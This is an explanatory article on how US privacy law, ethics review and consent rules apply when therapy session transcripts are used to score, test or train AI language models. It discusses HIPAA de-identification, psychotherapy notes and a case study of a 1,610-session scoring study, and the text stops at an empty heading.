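# Privacy and data-use licensing for therapy transcripts in AI research

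## How therapy sessions become research data

A therapy transcript is a word-for-word written record of a session between a therapist and a client. Psychologists have studied transcripts by hand for decades, marking where the therapist asked a question or showed empathy, for example. Large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can now do much of this marking. Researchers also use transcripts to test how well the models understand therapy and to train models to respond as a counsellor would. These uses take the text of a private conversation outside the consulting room, and they must comply with health privacy law, ethics rules for research on people, the dataset's licence, and the terms of any AI company whose service processes the text.

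### What a transcript holds that notes leave out

Therapists usually record a session in a short progress note. In *Effects of an Artificial Intelligence Platform for Behavioral Interventions on Depression*, a randomised trial of an AI platform for therapists, notes averaged 263 words among therapists who used the platform and 318 among those who did not. The notes covered the treatment plan, the techniques used, the client's response and the plan for next time. Some therapists also write process notes, which Creaser (2015), in *A Comparison of Audio Recordings and Therapist's Process Notes*, describes as accounts that the therapist produces from memory shortly after the session. Reidbord writes in *Psychotherapy notes* that sessions, like dreams, are easy to recall at first but soon forgotten.

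A therapy transcript is many times longer than a progress note. In *Preprocessing Large-Scale Conversational Datasets*, Mor Naim, Sadeh-Sharvit and colleagues (2025) analysed 22,337 recordings from US clinics, which lasted 2,707 seconds on average at about 2.17 words a second. That is about 5,900 words per recording, or roughly the length of twenty progress notes, and the average includes many short or accidental recordings. In the German sessions used in *Measuring Alliance and Symptom Severity in Psychotherapy Transcripts Using Bert Topic Modeling*, the patients alone spoke about 4,500 words per session.

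The therapist also chooses what goes into a note. A therapist can write "discussed conflict with sister", whereas the transcript has the sister's name, what she did, and the client's own words for it. The name is a direct identifier, a detail that points to one person by itself, and it is fairly easy to find and delete. Indirect identifiers are harder. These are details such as a job, a rare event or a family situation that single someone out only in combination with other facts. Even the way someone talks can identify them. *Barriers to sharing qualitative interview data and suggestions to overcome them*, a review of the literature on research interviews, includes the warning that a turn of phrase that means nothing to the researcher may identify the speaker to a reader who knows them.

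Clients talk a lot about other people. "Friend" and "mom" were among the fifteen nouns that clients used most in the recordings that Mor Naim and colleagues studied. The 2014 sales brochure for Alexander Street's *Counseling and Psychotherapy Transcripts Series*, a collection that libraries buy, opens with a sample of dialogue in which the client recalls that a man, apparently someone from the client's old home, stabbed a co-worker, and worries about the police coming after him again. Neither the man nor his co-worker was in the session or had any part in whatever the client agreed to.

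### Routes from the session to the dataset

Reidbord writes that few therapists need recordings outside research and certain styles of supervision. Clinical trials need them to check that therapists delivered the treatment being tested. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (Pillai, Roach and colleagues, 2026) used 420 sessions from two trials of therapy for people with schizophrenia and other psychotic illnesses. An institutional review board (IRB), the US name for a committee that approves research on people, had approved both trials, and participants consented before they were recorded. The team transcribed the audio on its own machines, used Microsoft's Presidio software to remove personal details, and kept only the resulting text. Other groups remove personal details by hand. For *Testing the Utility of Using Large Language Models to Create Personalized Networks* (2025), researchers read 77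 hour-long sessions with six clients and replaced personal details with tags such as HUSBAND and HOMETOWN. Those sessions averaged nearly thirteen hours per client, enough to cover a fair amount of a person's life.

Text-based services need no transcription because the conversations are already typed. *Prevalence of Cognitive Distortion Markers in a Suicide Prevention Chat Service* uses chats from 113, a Dutch suicide prevention service whose terms and conditions allow research on the conversations. People accept those terms by using the chat. An Indiana University review board approved the study, and the raw data stayed in a protected environment at 113.

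AI note-taking software has become a much larger source of session data. Mor Naim and colleagues studied recordings from Eleos Health, whose software processes sessions to give therapists feedback and draft their progress notes. Fifty US treatment programmes supplied the recordings between June 2020 and January 2024. Clients and therapists consented to secondary research by the company and could opt out of having their sessions processed. Eleos's own models removed identifiers before the research team saw any text. Routine recording also picks up unintended material, and the dataset included answering machines, talk between sessions and a rap song. When the team used a language model to sort 850 transcripts from clinical organisations, the model classed 113 of them as something other than a therapy session.

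Some transcripts come from published collections. Alexander Street, an academic publisher, says that hundreds of practising therapists supplied its transcripts and that all of them follow the American Psychological Association's guidelines on use and anonymity. It counted 4,000 sessions in a 2014 brochure and 6,000 in a later one. Libraries pay by subscription or buy permanent access. Montana State University Library offers the first volume to unlimited users on any networked campus computer, according to its catalogue page, *Counseling and Psychotherapy Transcripts Volume I*. The collection is older than the current AI models and was first meant for teaching. McAuliffe (2008), in *Counseling and Psychotherapy Transcripts, Client Narratives, and Reference Works*, recommended it as a way for trainee counsellors to learn from real sessions. Some newer collections were made for AI developers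 from the start. *A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling* uses a counselling dataset from AI Hub, a South Korean data platform. The dataset's makers obtained consent when they collected the data and replaced identifiers with markers such as @NAME and @SCHOOL.

Demonstration videos are the most public source of session data. EBSCO's *APA PsycTherapy* describes a database of unscripted sessions with well-known therapists, which the American Psychological Association produces for teaching. The Medical Library Association's *Access APA PsycTherapy through EBSCO* lists more than 500 videos with synchronised transcripts. Research teams reuse such material. *DiaCBT* (2025), a dialogue dataset for AI counselling, started from 53 cognitive behavioural therapy transcripts taken from the association's website and from books.

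### Scoring, testing and training

The simplest use is scoring, in which a researcher gives an existing model part of a transcript and gets back a rating or label, without changing the model. Mor Naim and colleagues sorted the Eleos recordings this way. They sent transcripts to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet through Amazon's Bedrock platform, which they chose because it neither stored the data nor used it for training.

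Researchers test a model by comparing its answers with people's answers. Two expert supervisors rated 30 sessions from Pillai and colleagues' collection, each on a 60-item checklist, which gave 1,800 judgements. The model the team chose agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.46 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.71 between the two supervisors. The same model then scored 102 sessions from the second trial. All of the models ran on the team's own hardware, and no outside company received the transcripts.

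During training, developers adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its responses look more like the training examples. In *A Multistage Fine-Tuning and Empathy Alignment Approach for an Emotional Support Dialogue*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 104,897 counsellor responses derived from the sessions of a Chinese counselling service with 68 counsellors and 4,063 clients. They held out 44 cases for testing.

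One part of that project doesn't fit well under any of the three headings. Wang and colleagues also kept a pool of 7,530 real counsellor responses. For each new message, their system finds similar examples in the pool and adds them to the model's prompt. This doesn't change the model's weights, but the running system still contains text from real sessions.

### The legal terms

The main health privacy law in the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies only to certain organisations. It binds covered entities, which are health care providers that bill electronically, health plans, and the clearinghouses that process billing data between them. It also binds business associates, the companies that handle protected health information for a covered entity under a contract called a business associate agreement. Protected health information is health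 information that one of these organisations holds and that identifies a person or reasonably could.

Under HIPAA, when a clinic that bills insurers uses AI note-taking software, the clinic is a covered entity, the software company is its business associate, and a transcript with names in it is protected health information. A therapist who takes only cash and never deals electronically with an insurer is not a covered entity. A researcher who reads published transcripts through a university library usually is not one either. A therapist's notes on session content belong to a special category, psychotherapy notes, if they are kept separate from the medical record. Disclosing them generally requires the client's specific authorisation.

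"De-identified", "pseudonymised" and "anonymous" have different meanings, though researchers often use them interchangeably. Under HIPAA, a US law, text is de-identified if someone has removed 18 listed kinds of identifier and does not know that the remaining text could identify anyone (the Safe Harbor method), or if a qualified expert has documented that the risk of identification is very small (Expert Determination). HIPAA's Privacy Rule then no longer applies to the text.

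The other two terms, "pseudonymised" and "anonymous", come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych (2025) explain in *Towards Privacy-aware Mental Health AI Models* that the GDPR covers any information about a person who can be identified directly or indirectly, including through mental, cultural or social characteristics. Pseudonymised data can be linked back to a person using separately kept information, such as a clinic's list showing who client 17 is. Data is anonymous only if nobody can identify anyone in it by means they are reasonably likely to use. Mandal and colleagues point out that these definitions are hard to apply to therapy text because, while removing identifiers from a table is straightforward, a personal story can reveal them in passing.

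Researchers use terms like "de-identified" more loosely than the law defines them. The Dutch chat study, for instance, calls its data de-identified because each conversation got a random label. The label replaces the client's name on the file but leaves the conversation unchanged.

### One study: 37 clients, 1,610 sessions

In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh, took the library route and used the transcripts mainly for scoring. They wanted to know whether clients open up more just after a therapist shows empathy or asks an exploratory question. The journal version (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026), published on 5 November 2026 under the same title with "LLM" spelled out as "Large Language Model", has the same figures and ethics statement.

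The transcripts came from Alexander Street. After dropping group and family sessions, the team had 1,610 one-to-one sessions with 37 clients, containing 243,407 utterances, or turns at speaking. That is about 44 sessions and 6,600 turns per client, including the therapist's turns. The clients came to therapy with 118 different conditions between them, and the topics included childhood trauma and sexual abuse.

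Chen and colleagues wrote a prompt with a definition and a scale for each thing they wanted to measure. They sent it to a commercial model with the turn to rate and some of the preceding conversation, repeated this three times per turn, and averaged the ratings. Based on the published figures, this took roughly 1.5 million requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated empathy, exploration, rapport and self-disclosure, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash rated nine emotions. The prompt for self-disclosure counts a client's age, occupation and "details about family members" as medium disclosure. Its example of high disclosure is mostly about two other people: Rachel, who hardly leaves her room, and Tim, who thinks she needs space.

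To check the ratings, 27 trained students rated samples of the same material, and the team compared six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic against them. Agreement for the measures used in the study ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect. The team acknowledges that the students were not clinicians. The main analysis used 119,233 client turns from 1,573 sessions. It excluded each client's first session because there was no earlier session to provide a rapport score. Empathy and exploration in the therapist's last turn were each associated with slightly more disclosure in the client's next turn (a standardised coefficient of 0.086 for both), and rapport in the previous session made no measurable difference. The team could not compare groups of clients because the corpus has no names or genders.

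Their ethics statement rests on three claims:

- **The licence.** The team used the transcripts under a non-exclusive licence, solely for research, educational or other strictly non-commercial purposes, and in a manner consistent with US fair use provisions and international law. All the co-authors were authorised users.
- **No human subjects.** Guidance from the US National Institutes of Health does not count secondary research as human subjects research when the team has no access to identifiers. Alexander Street's transcripts were de-identified before release, and the researchers had no key linking them to individuals, so the study needed no IRB review.
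- **No training on the data.** The API, the interface through which the team's software sent text to the models and received answers, does not use submitted data to train or improve them. Scoring the transcripts therefore did not turn them into training data.

Other researchers reason similarly. *Leveraging large language models for automated depression screening* needed no ethics approval, according to its authors, because it used only publicly available, anonymised interviews. AI researchers also continue to cite the Alexander Street collection, as in *Move by Move* (2026), a study of how language models conduct psychotherapy. Whether each of the three claims holds depends on a different document: the publisher's licence, the federal rules on research and the AI provider's terms. What the 37 clients agreed to is a separate question that traces back to the therapists who supplied the sessions.

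## Consent and ethics review in the United States

A clinic that wants to give session transcripts to a researcher must deal with two sets of federal rules. HIPAA covers the release of the information. The Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with people, covers the study itself, including whether an IRB must review it and whether participants must consent. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes both, but their requirements differ. *Administrative burden of IRB waiver of the authorization requirement*, advice to HHS from 2004, gives the example of a researcher who reviews old patient charts and records nothing that identifies anyone. That study can be exempt from the Common Rule and still need permission under HIPAA.

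### HIPAA's permissions for research

HIPAA's Privacy Rule mostly treats all types of health information alike. HHS's *HIPAA Privacy Rule and Sharing Info Related to Mental Health* names psychotherapy notes as an exception. A therapy transcript in a client's ordinary chart therefore has about the same protection as a blood test result, and a covered entity can release it for research in four main ways.

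Written authorisation is the only HIPAA route for releasing transcripts to researchers that involves asking the client. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization is required* (2020) lists what the form must contain: a specific description of the information, who will release it, who will receive it, each purpose, an expiry date and a signature. The form must also warn that the recipient might pass the information on, at which point HIPAA may no longer protect it. For research, the expiry date can be "none". A clinic generally can't refuse to treat someone who won't sign, though it can require a signature for treatment being studied in a trial. Clients can revoke an authorisation in writing, but that doesn't undo what the clinic has already done in reliance on it. Revocation probably has little effect once a researcher has trained a model on the transcript.

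HHS also accepts authorisation for future research, as long as the form describes that research well enough for the person to reasonably expect their information to be used that way. Whether a form meets this standard is a judgement call. Someone who signed a form in 2013 for "research on therapist training" might expect a psychologist to listen to the tape, but it's much less clear that they would expect a commercial language model to rate every sentence.

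The second option is a waiver, which lets the research go ahead without the client's authorisation. An IRB can grant one, as can a privacy board, a committee with at least one member who has no ties to the clinic or the research. According to eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, the board must find that the privacy risk is minimal and that the research couldn't practicably be done without both the waiver and the identifiable information. A finding of minimal risk requires plans to protect the identifiers and to destroy them as early as possible, and written assurances against reuse.

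These criteria are hard to meet together when the data are transcripts. If software can reliably remove identifiers, the team has a weak case for needing the raw text, and if it can't, a board should hesitate to call the privacy risk of using that text minimal. HIPAA does give clients a right to an account of such disclosures over the previous six years, but for disclosures involving fifty or more records, the clinic can instead provide a list of studies that may have included theirs.

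To create a limited data set, the clinic removes sixteen kinds of direct identifier, such as names and phone numbers, but can leave in the town, ZIP code and dates. The data is still protected health information, so the recipient must sign a data use agreement, a contract limiting what they may do with it. eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* lists the required terms, which include not identifying or contacting anyone, reporting improper uses, and holding subcontractors to the same conditions. The sixteen identifiers don't include Safe Harbor's catch-all for any other unique identifying characteristic, so as the rule is written, a limited data set could keep the story of a client who was the only survivor of a local accident.

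None of this is needed if a clinic de-identifies the transcript by Safe Harbor or Expert Determination. The clinic doesn't need permission to remove the identifiers either, because eCFR's *Definitions*, current to August 2026, counts creating de-identified data among "health care operations", the routine business that a clinic can carry out without authorisation. A clinic can therefore de-identify a client's transcript and pass it to a researcher or an AI company without asking the client.

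Health care operations also include quality assessment, provided that generalisable knowledge isn't the main aim. So a clinic with a suitable contract with a model's provider could use the model to score its own identifiable sessions for internal quality control without authorisation. To score them for a journal article, it would need an authorisation or a waiver. HHS planned a final rule amending the Privacy Rule for August 2026, but the changes listed in Inside Privacy's *OMB Publishes 2026 Unified Agenda* concern areas such as patients' access to their records and disclosures in emergencies, not research.

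### Is a transcript a psychotherapy note?

For psychotherapy notes, the exceptions to the authorisation requirement are narrow. The therapist who wrote the notes can use them for treatment, and the clinic can use them to train students and practitioners or to defend itself if the client sues. There are also a few exceptions for legal duties, oversight and threats to safety. The research waiver isn't one of the exceptions. The authorisation must also be separate from other forms, so a trial can't include it in its general consent document. Read literally, the rule might require authorisation to de-identify the notes, since it covers "any use" and removing identifiers is a use, but that reading isn't settled.

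Much therefore depends on whether a recording or an automatic transcript counts as psychotherapy notes. Federal regulations (eCFR) define these as notes "recorded (in any medium)" by a mental health professional that document or analyse the conversation in a counselling session and are separate from the rest of the medical record. A recording could plausibly qualify, since it documents the conversation more fully than written notes and "any medium" seems to include audio. Even then, the definition excludes some of what a client and therapist discuss, such as medication, test results and summaries of the diagnosis.

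The claim looks weaker next to HHS's reasons for the rule, which the law firm Bricker Graydon reprints in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. HHS protected these notes partly because they are the therapist's personal memory aids and are "of little or no use to others". A full transcript is useful to a great many people. HHS adds that notes which a therapist routinely shares are by definition not psychotherapy notes, and that the protection doesn't extend to the same information in another location. The likely results, going by where the transcript is, look like this:

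| Where the transcript is | Psychotherapy note? |
|---|---|
| The therapist's separate file, for the therapist's use only | Arguably |
| The client's ordinary medical record | No |
| A note-taking company's servers | Doubtful |
| A trial archive, for supervisors and raters | No, because the team made it to share |
| A de-identified research corpus | No, and the Privacy Rule no longer applies |

The note-taking companies are the hardest case. NPR's *Therapists are using AI to take notes* reports that one of them, Berries, deletes the audio immediately and stores the transcripts on US servers. SimplePractice says 250,000 therapists use its software, according to ClearHealthCosts (2026). It saves the finished note to the client's record, then de-identifies the transcript and cuts its link to the client and therapist. Both companies keep the transcript separate from the medical record, as HIPAA's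 definition of psychotherapy notes requires. But software produced the transcript, a company holds it, and its purpose is to generate a note for the record, parts of which routinely go to insurers. The best argument that the transcript still qualifies is that the company only stores it for the therapist. HHS has accepted that therapists can keep separate notes inside an electronic record system, and it treats typed and handwritten notes alike. That argument is much weaker if the company uses the text for its own purposes.

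Somewhat absurdly, a therapist's brief speculation about a client, kept separately from the medical record, has stronger legal protection than a verbatim transcript of the session that prompted it.

### Addiction treatment and state law

A separate regulation, 42 CFR Part 2, covers records from federally assisted programmes for substance use treatment. Coverage depends on the programme rather than the topic, so the record of a conversation about drinking is covered if it comes from a federally funded addiction clinic, but generally not if it comes from an ordinary private therapist.

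Part 2 is now much closer to HIPAA than it used to be. According to ICD10monitor's *Important HIPAA Changes You Should Know About*, a 2024 rule lets patients give a single consent for treatment, payment and health care operations. That consent doesn't cover research. Before releasing identifiable records for research, the programme's director must determine that the researcher has an authorisation or a waiver, or has met the federal rules on human subjects. The researcher is then also bound by Part 2 and can publish only aggregate results that don't identify anyone.

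Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Deadline on HIPAA Policy Changes* describes Part 2's version of psychotherapy notes, called substance use counselling notes, which programmes must keep apart from other records and which need a separate consent. HHS now enforces these rules through a civil programme. HIPAA Guide's *The Deadline for Updating Notices of Privacy Practices Has Passed* reports that the department has accepted complaints since 16 February 2026, and Thomson Reuters' *HHS Issues Updated Model Notices of Privacy Practices* mentions a new online portal for reporting breaches.

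State law can also be stricter than HIPAA, as it is in Illinois. The state's Mental Health and Developmental Disabilities Confidentiality Act covers what clients tell therapists as well as the records therapists keep. Consent to disclosure must be in writing and must specify the recipient, the purpose, the nature of the information and the calendar date on which the consent ends. Blanket consent to the release of unspecified information is invalid. A HIPAA research authorisation, by contrast, can run indefinitely. Anyone harmed by a violation of the act can sue, which HIPAA doesn't allow. But the act also lets a researcher reviewing a therapist or agency use client records without consent if the personally identifiable data is removed first.

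### The Common Rule and the "no human subjects" claim

The Common Rule applies to most federally funded research and some privately funded research. It defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information through interaction or intervention, or obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information. Information is identifiable if the researcher knows, or could readily ascertain, whose it is. The rule, including its consent requirements, does not apply to studies with no human subjects.

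Some studies involve human subjects but are exempt from most of the rule's requirements. The exemption for secondary research, meaning research on material collected for another purpose, covers publicly available information and certain uses that HIPAA already regulates. It also covers information that the researcher records in a form that doesn't readily identify anyone, provided the researcher doesn't contact the subjects or try to re-identify them. Since a 2018 revision, a university's research office can decide that a study is exempt without sending it to the IRB.

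Chen and colleagues claimed the stronger status, no human subjects at all, for their study of Alexander Street transcripts. To qualify, the sessions must not have taken place for the study, and they didn't. The team must also have had no names and no linking key, and there is no particular reason to doubt them on that.

The transcripts could still identify clients even without names. The guidance the researchers cite concerns access to identifiers, but the regulation's test is whether they could readily work out who someone is. For this, their ethics statement relies on the publisher's de-identification. They also write that the anonymisation followed "ethical research standards and HIPAA rules", without saying whether that means Safe Harbor or Expert Determination, and they don't describe any check of their own. Each client has about 44 sessions, which is a lot of text in which a job, a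 town or an unusual family history could appear.

The claim that the study doesn't involve human subjects probably holds under the regulation, mainly because the test is whether researchers can "readily" ascertain who a client is. Researchers who would need days of investigation to identify a client can't readily do so, and these researchers had no reason to try. But the claim depends on de-identification that a publisher did years earlier and the team took on trust. If the de-identification was poor, the study might still qualify for an exemption, for example on the grounds that the transcripts are publicly available, although a subscription library only arguably counts. Many universities also want the IRB office, not the researchers, to decide whether a study involves human subjects, and the ethics statement doesn't mention any such decision.

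### Consent in a trial and in a user agreement

*Assessing the accuracy of automatic speech recognition for psychotherapy* (Miner, Haque et al., 2020) used recordings from a trial that compared two ways of training college counsellors. The trial team obtained written consent from both patients and therapists, and recorded the sessions at 23 counselling sites between 2013 and 2016 for use in assessing the therapists. Miner and colleagues designed their study after the trial had started. They ran 100 of the sessions, each with a different patient, through Google's commercial speech-to-text service and compared the results with human transcripts. The software got about a quarter of the words wrong.

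This is close to the best case for consent, but the patients, who knew about the recording and signed for it, did so for a trial about training therapists. Stanford's IRB reviewed the new study and approved the consent procedures, and the university's information security office assessed how the team stored and sent the data. The board, not the patients, decided that the original consent and these safeguards were enough for the new use. Miner and colleagues call for better governance to limit unintended uses of such intimate data.

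The other model is consent through a platform's terms. In *Association of Health Care Work With Anxiety and Depression*, Malgaroli, Tseng and colleagues (2023) compared messages that 820 US health care workers and 820 matched patients sent to their therapists during the first wave of COVID-19. They used Talkspace, an online therapy company where one of the researchers works. The company donated a free month of therapy to the health care workers. All patients and clinicians had agreed to research use of their data, in de-identified and aggregated form, in the user agreement they accepted before using the platform. Unlike Chen and colleagues, the team sought IRB review for its de-identified text, and Cornell's IRB approved the study.

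An agreement like this has the advantage over the trial form of mentioning reuse from the start, but it's less of a free choice. The patients accepted it on the way into treatment, and 601 of the 820 health care workers had moderate to severe anxiety or depression when they began. It would probably fail as a HIPAA authorisation, because a clinic can't normally make treatment depend on signing one or combine it with unrelated documents. The researchers didn't need an authorisation, though, because they worked with de-identified messages.

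The study also gives a sense of what consent to de-identified use covers. An algorithm removed names, places, dates and other identifiers, and for privacy reasons the researchers did not receive the workers' professional registration details. They then wrote a program to infer each person's occupation from what they had said in therapy, and counted 414 nurses and 148 physicians. This didn't identify anyone, and the published topics are lists of common words that reveal very little about any one person. But the paper notes that some health care workers face professional stigma for seeking treatment, and their occupation could still be inferred from the de-identified text.

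### Professional codes and patients' expectations

Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists must get each client's permission before recording their voice or image. They may publish confidential information that identifies a client only if they take reasonable steps to disguise the client, have written consent, or have legal authority. Disguise works well for case studies, where the author can change the client's job or turn a brother into a cousin, but it suits transcripts badly because researchers value them for being word for word.

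The APA ethics code normally requires informed consent for research. Psychologists can do archival research without it, but only if disclosure wouldn't put people at risk of legal liability or damage their finances, employability or reputation. Most therapy transcripts are unlikely to meet that condition. The code also makes an exception for research that the law or institutional rules otherwise permit. A psychologist with a de-identified corpus can rely on this second exception, in which case the need for consent depends on HIPAA and the Common Rule.

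Newer guidance is stricter. *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (2026), a report by the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, a division of the American Psychological Association, states that patients are entitled to meaningful disclosure of how AI tools are used in their care and "a genuine opportunity to decline". The report, which is not official policy, treats de-identification as a minimum standard and warns that the details that make a case worth analysing often identify people. The Australian Psychological Society's guidelines go further by requiring written consent for each specific tool, so a client who agrees to an AI scribe hasn't agreed to any other tool.

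Patients' reactions vary. Professor Sharp, who speaks for the Australian guidelines, says that clients are if anything too willing to agree, and that psychologists may need to slow the process down. Johnston (2026) describes Molly Quinn, a librarian in Arkansas who had trusted her therapist for two years. Halfway through a session, Quinn noticed that the therapist had propped up an iPad and wasn't taking notes, and she later realised that an AI tool had recorded the conversation without her consent. These accounts are compatible, because someone who would have agreed if asked might well be upset to find out afterwards. Neither shows how many patients would agree to research use, which is a bigger request than note-taking.

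### Relatives and other people in the transcript

Only the client signs a HIPAA authorisation, not the people the client talks about. Under both Safe Harbor and the limited data set, the clinic must also remove the listed identifiers of the client's "relatives, employers, or household members", but not those of friends, former partners or colleagues. In Alexander Street's sample dialogue, the man who stabbed a co-worker might not fall into any of the protected groups, and neither might the co-worker. Most removal software looks for every name, whoever it belongs to, so the gap matters more for the stories clients tell about these people than for their names.

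The Common Rule is broader here, at least in principle. Its definition of a human subject covers any living person about whom a researcher obtains identifiable private information, and does not require the person to have taken part. If a transcript identifies the client's sister and describes her breakdown, she could be a human subject of the study even though she has never heard of it. Her information can be as sensitive as the client's, and it is directly relevant to studies of self-disclosure because Chen and colleagues' scale counts details about family members.

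Asking a client's sister for consent to use a transcript that discusses her would usually be a bad idea. The request would breach the client's confidentiality by revealing that the client is in therapy and has talked about her. A review board can waive consent in such a case, and probably should. Researchers should still remove details that identify the sister as carefully as those that identify the client, leave her story out of published examples, and not try to find out who she is. If they fail, she has little recourse under HIPAA. The right to an accounting of disclosures belongs to the client, so the sister would most likely learn about the transcript by recognising herself in it.

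## What HIPAA counts as de-identified

Under HIPAA (45 CFR 164.514), a transcript is de-identified if it doesn't identify anyone and the clinic has no reasonable basis to believe that it could. A clinic can show this through either Safe Harbor or Expert Determination. HHS's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) explains how the department interprets the regulation. NCVHS (2017), the committee that advises HHS on health data, called Safe Harbor the most commonly used approach.

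Neither method guarantees anonymity. When HHS wrote the rule in 2000, some commenters objected that no record about a person can be truly de-identified. HHS agreed that the probability of identification can't be reduced to exactly zero, but replied that the law calls for balancing that risk against the usefulness of the data (Bricker Graydon reprints the exchange). HHS also refused to let clinics de-identify records by removing only direct identifiers, because the remaining data would often still identify someone.

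### The Safe Harbor list

The 18 kinds of identifier in eCFR fall into seven groups:

| Group | What the clinic must remove |
|---|---|
| Names | All names |
| Places | Anything smaller than a state, such as a street address, city, county or ZIP code, except the first three digits of most ZIP codes |
| Dates and ages | Every part of a date except the year; ages over 89, unless grouped as "90 or older" |
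| Contact and online details | Phone and fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses, IP addresses |
| Numbers | Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers; vehicle and device identifiers |
| The body | Fingerprints, voice prints and other biometric identifiers; full-face photographs |
| Catch-all | Any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code |

Parts of an identifier count too, such as a patient's initials or the last four digits of a Social Security number, which are both HHS examples. The first three digits of a ZIP code can stay only if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. Age (up to 89), gender, ethnicity and marital status aren't on the list and can stay. So can whatever the client says about their marriage, childhood or symptoms, unless the catch-all applies.

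A clinic may also give each client a code, so that a researcher can tell which sessions belong to the same person. The clinic can't build the code from information about the client, such as a birth date, and it must keep the key to itself. The code also lets a reader combine a job mentioned in one session with a house described in another.

The list doesn't cover the therapist or the client's friends. HHS sees no explicit requirement to remove the names of providers or clinic staff, though a clinic can remove them and other laws may require it. This probably makes little difference in a hospital dataset, since one surgeon operates on many patients. A therapist in private practice sees far fewer people, and the therapist's name usually leads to an office address, so leaving it in defeats much of the purpose of deleting the client's town.

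### A list designed for tables

HHS wanted Safe Harbor to be an "easily followed, cook book approach", and it was thinking mostly of tables. When some commenters complained that identifiers might be buried in long text fields, HHS replied in the Federal Register (2000) that it saw no alternative to removing them. It added that unstructured text had "little or no value" in de-identified data, so clinics would delete it anyway. A therapy corpus, however, consists entirely of unstructured text. HHS also considered requiring clinics to remove all proper nouns, but decided against it because it expected a heavy burden for very little gain in privacy.

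HHS based the 20,000-person threshold for ZIP codes on Census Bureau simulations of how often a person's combination of characteristics is unique in an area. With about six characteristics to match on, increasing the area's population beyond 20,000 did little to reduce the share of unique records. With ten characteristics, that point was about 50,000 people, and with fifteen, about 80,000. HHS chose the lowest figure because it expected that removing the listed identifiers would leave few demographic details.

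Including occupation greatly increases the share of people who are unique in a dataset. In a National Center for Health Statistics simulation that matched people on nine characteristics, including occupation, about 14% of the sample was unique in a population of 100,000. Without occupation, the figure fell to about 3%. HHS remarked that occupation was less likely to appear in health data. That was reasonable for insurance claims, but people often talk about work in therapy, and Malgaroli and colleagues' program found enough information about occupation in de-identified messages to count the nurses and physicians.

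HHS fairly answered worries about uniqueness by pointing out that identifying a unique record also requires a database that lists the same characteristics next to a name, and a reason to spend the time. In 2000 HHS judged that such databases were limited and that people were unlikely to make the effort, and it promised to monitor the risk and adjust Safe Harbor if necessary. The same 18 categories were still in force in July 2026. *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* (Hughes, 2026) describes a newer Privacy Rule amendment on giving patients faster access to their own records and sharing data with apps.

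### Actual knowledge

Removing the listed identifiers isn't enough if the clinic has actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the client, alone or in combination with other information. HHS defines actual knowledge as clear and direct knowledge, which means that the clinic has itself concluded that the information could identify someone. HHS first proposed a stricter test, which required the clinic to have "no reason to believe" that the information was still identifiable, but dropped it after commenters called it impossible to meet.

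HHS describes four clinics that would fail this test. The first knows that a record gives the patient's occupation as former president of the state university. Almost any further detail, such as age or state, would reveal who the patient is, so the clinic must make a good-faith effort to remove the occupation. The second knows that a record describes the birth of an unusually large number of children at once and that the press covered it. The third is about to give data to a researcher on its staff who would recognise a relative in the dataset from the relative's series of operations. The fourth has been told that the recipient has a table or algorithm for identifying patients.

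The example of the researcher's relative is the closest to the risk in therapy transcripts. The reader most likely to recognise a client is probably someone who lived through the events, such as a sister or a former husband, and could do so without a database. But the example depends on the clinic knowing who will receive the data and that a family member is in it, and a clinic that contributes to a public corpus doesn't know either of these things.

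Under Safe Harbor, knowing that re-identification is possible in general doesn't count as "actual knowledge" that a patient could be identified. HHS accepts that a clinic may know of published methods for identifying people in de-identified records, and doesn't expect it to presume that every recipient can use them. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to infer patients' sex and neighbourhood from de-identified hospital notes. A clinic director who had read the paper could still release transcripts under Safe Harbor.

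Read literally, the test also favors clinics that don't check their de-identified transcripts. In the university president example, the clinic was aware of the revealing detail, so HHS treats it as knowing that the patient could be identified. A clinic that runs software over a thousand transcripts and reads none of them isn't aware of any such details, whereas staff who check the output might notice something and have to fix it. The catch-all closes part of this gap because it applies whether or not anyone has noticed the unique characteristic. It does less about ordinary details that point to one person only in combination. HHS would presumably object to a clinic that deliberately avoided looking, but its guidance doesn't discuss that case.

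### Free text

HHS applies the same list to free text as to labelled fields, so a clinic must remove a listed identifier wherever it appears "if it is recognizable as an identifier". If a note mentions that the patient is executive vice president of the state university, the clinic must remove that. If the intake notes contain only "Newark, NJ", the clinic can leave it in, because Newark might be the patient's home, a previous doctor's town or the scene of a car accident.

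The mention of Newark helps someone trying to identify the patient, whatever the reason for it. Therapy transcripts are full of half-explained references like "the Newark thing", because the client and therapist both know what they mean. But a whole session usually gives more context than an intake note, and once a reader can tell that the client lives in Newark, the clinic has to remove the city's name.

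Software can miss names that a person would spot immediately. In *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026), one model trained on a standard set of clinical notes found only 39% of the names in a different set.

HHS's warning about narratives applies to therapy more directly than anything else in the guidance. HHS writes that when a physician documents a patient's history or lifestyle, the text is rich in information and "may provide context that readily allows for patient identification". Nearly every therapy transcript fits that description. HHS still relies on the actual knowledge test for narratives rather than requiring Expert Determination, so whether the clinic must remove more details depends on what it knows about the particular record. That test is a weak safeguard for this kind of text, and the warning is a good reason to bring in an expert anyway.

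### Expert Determination

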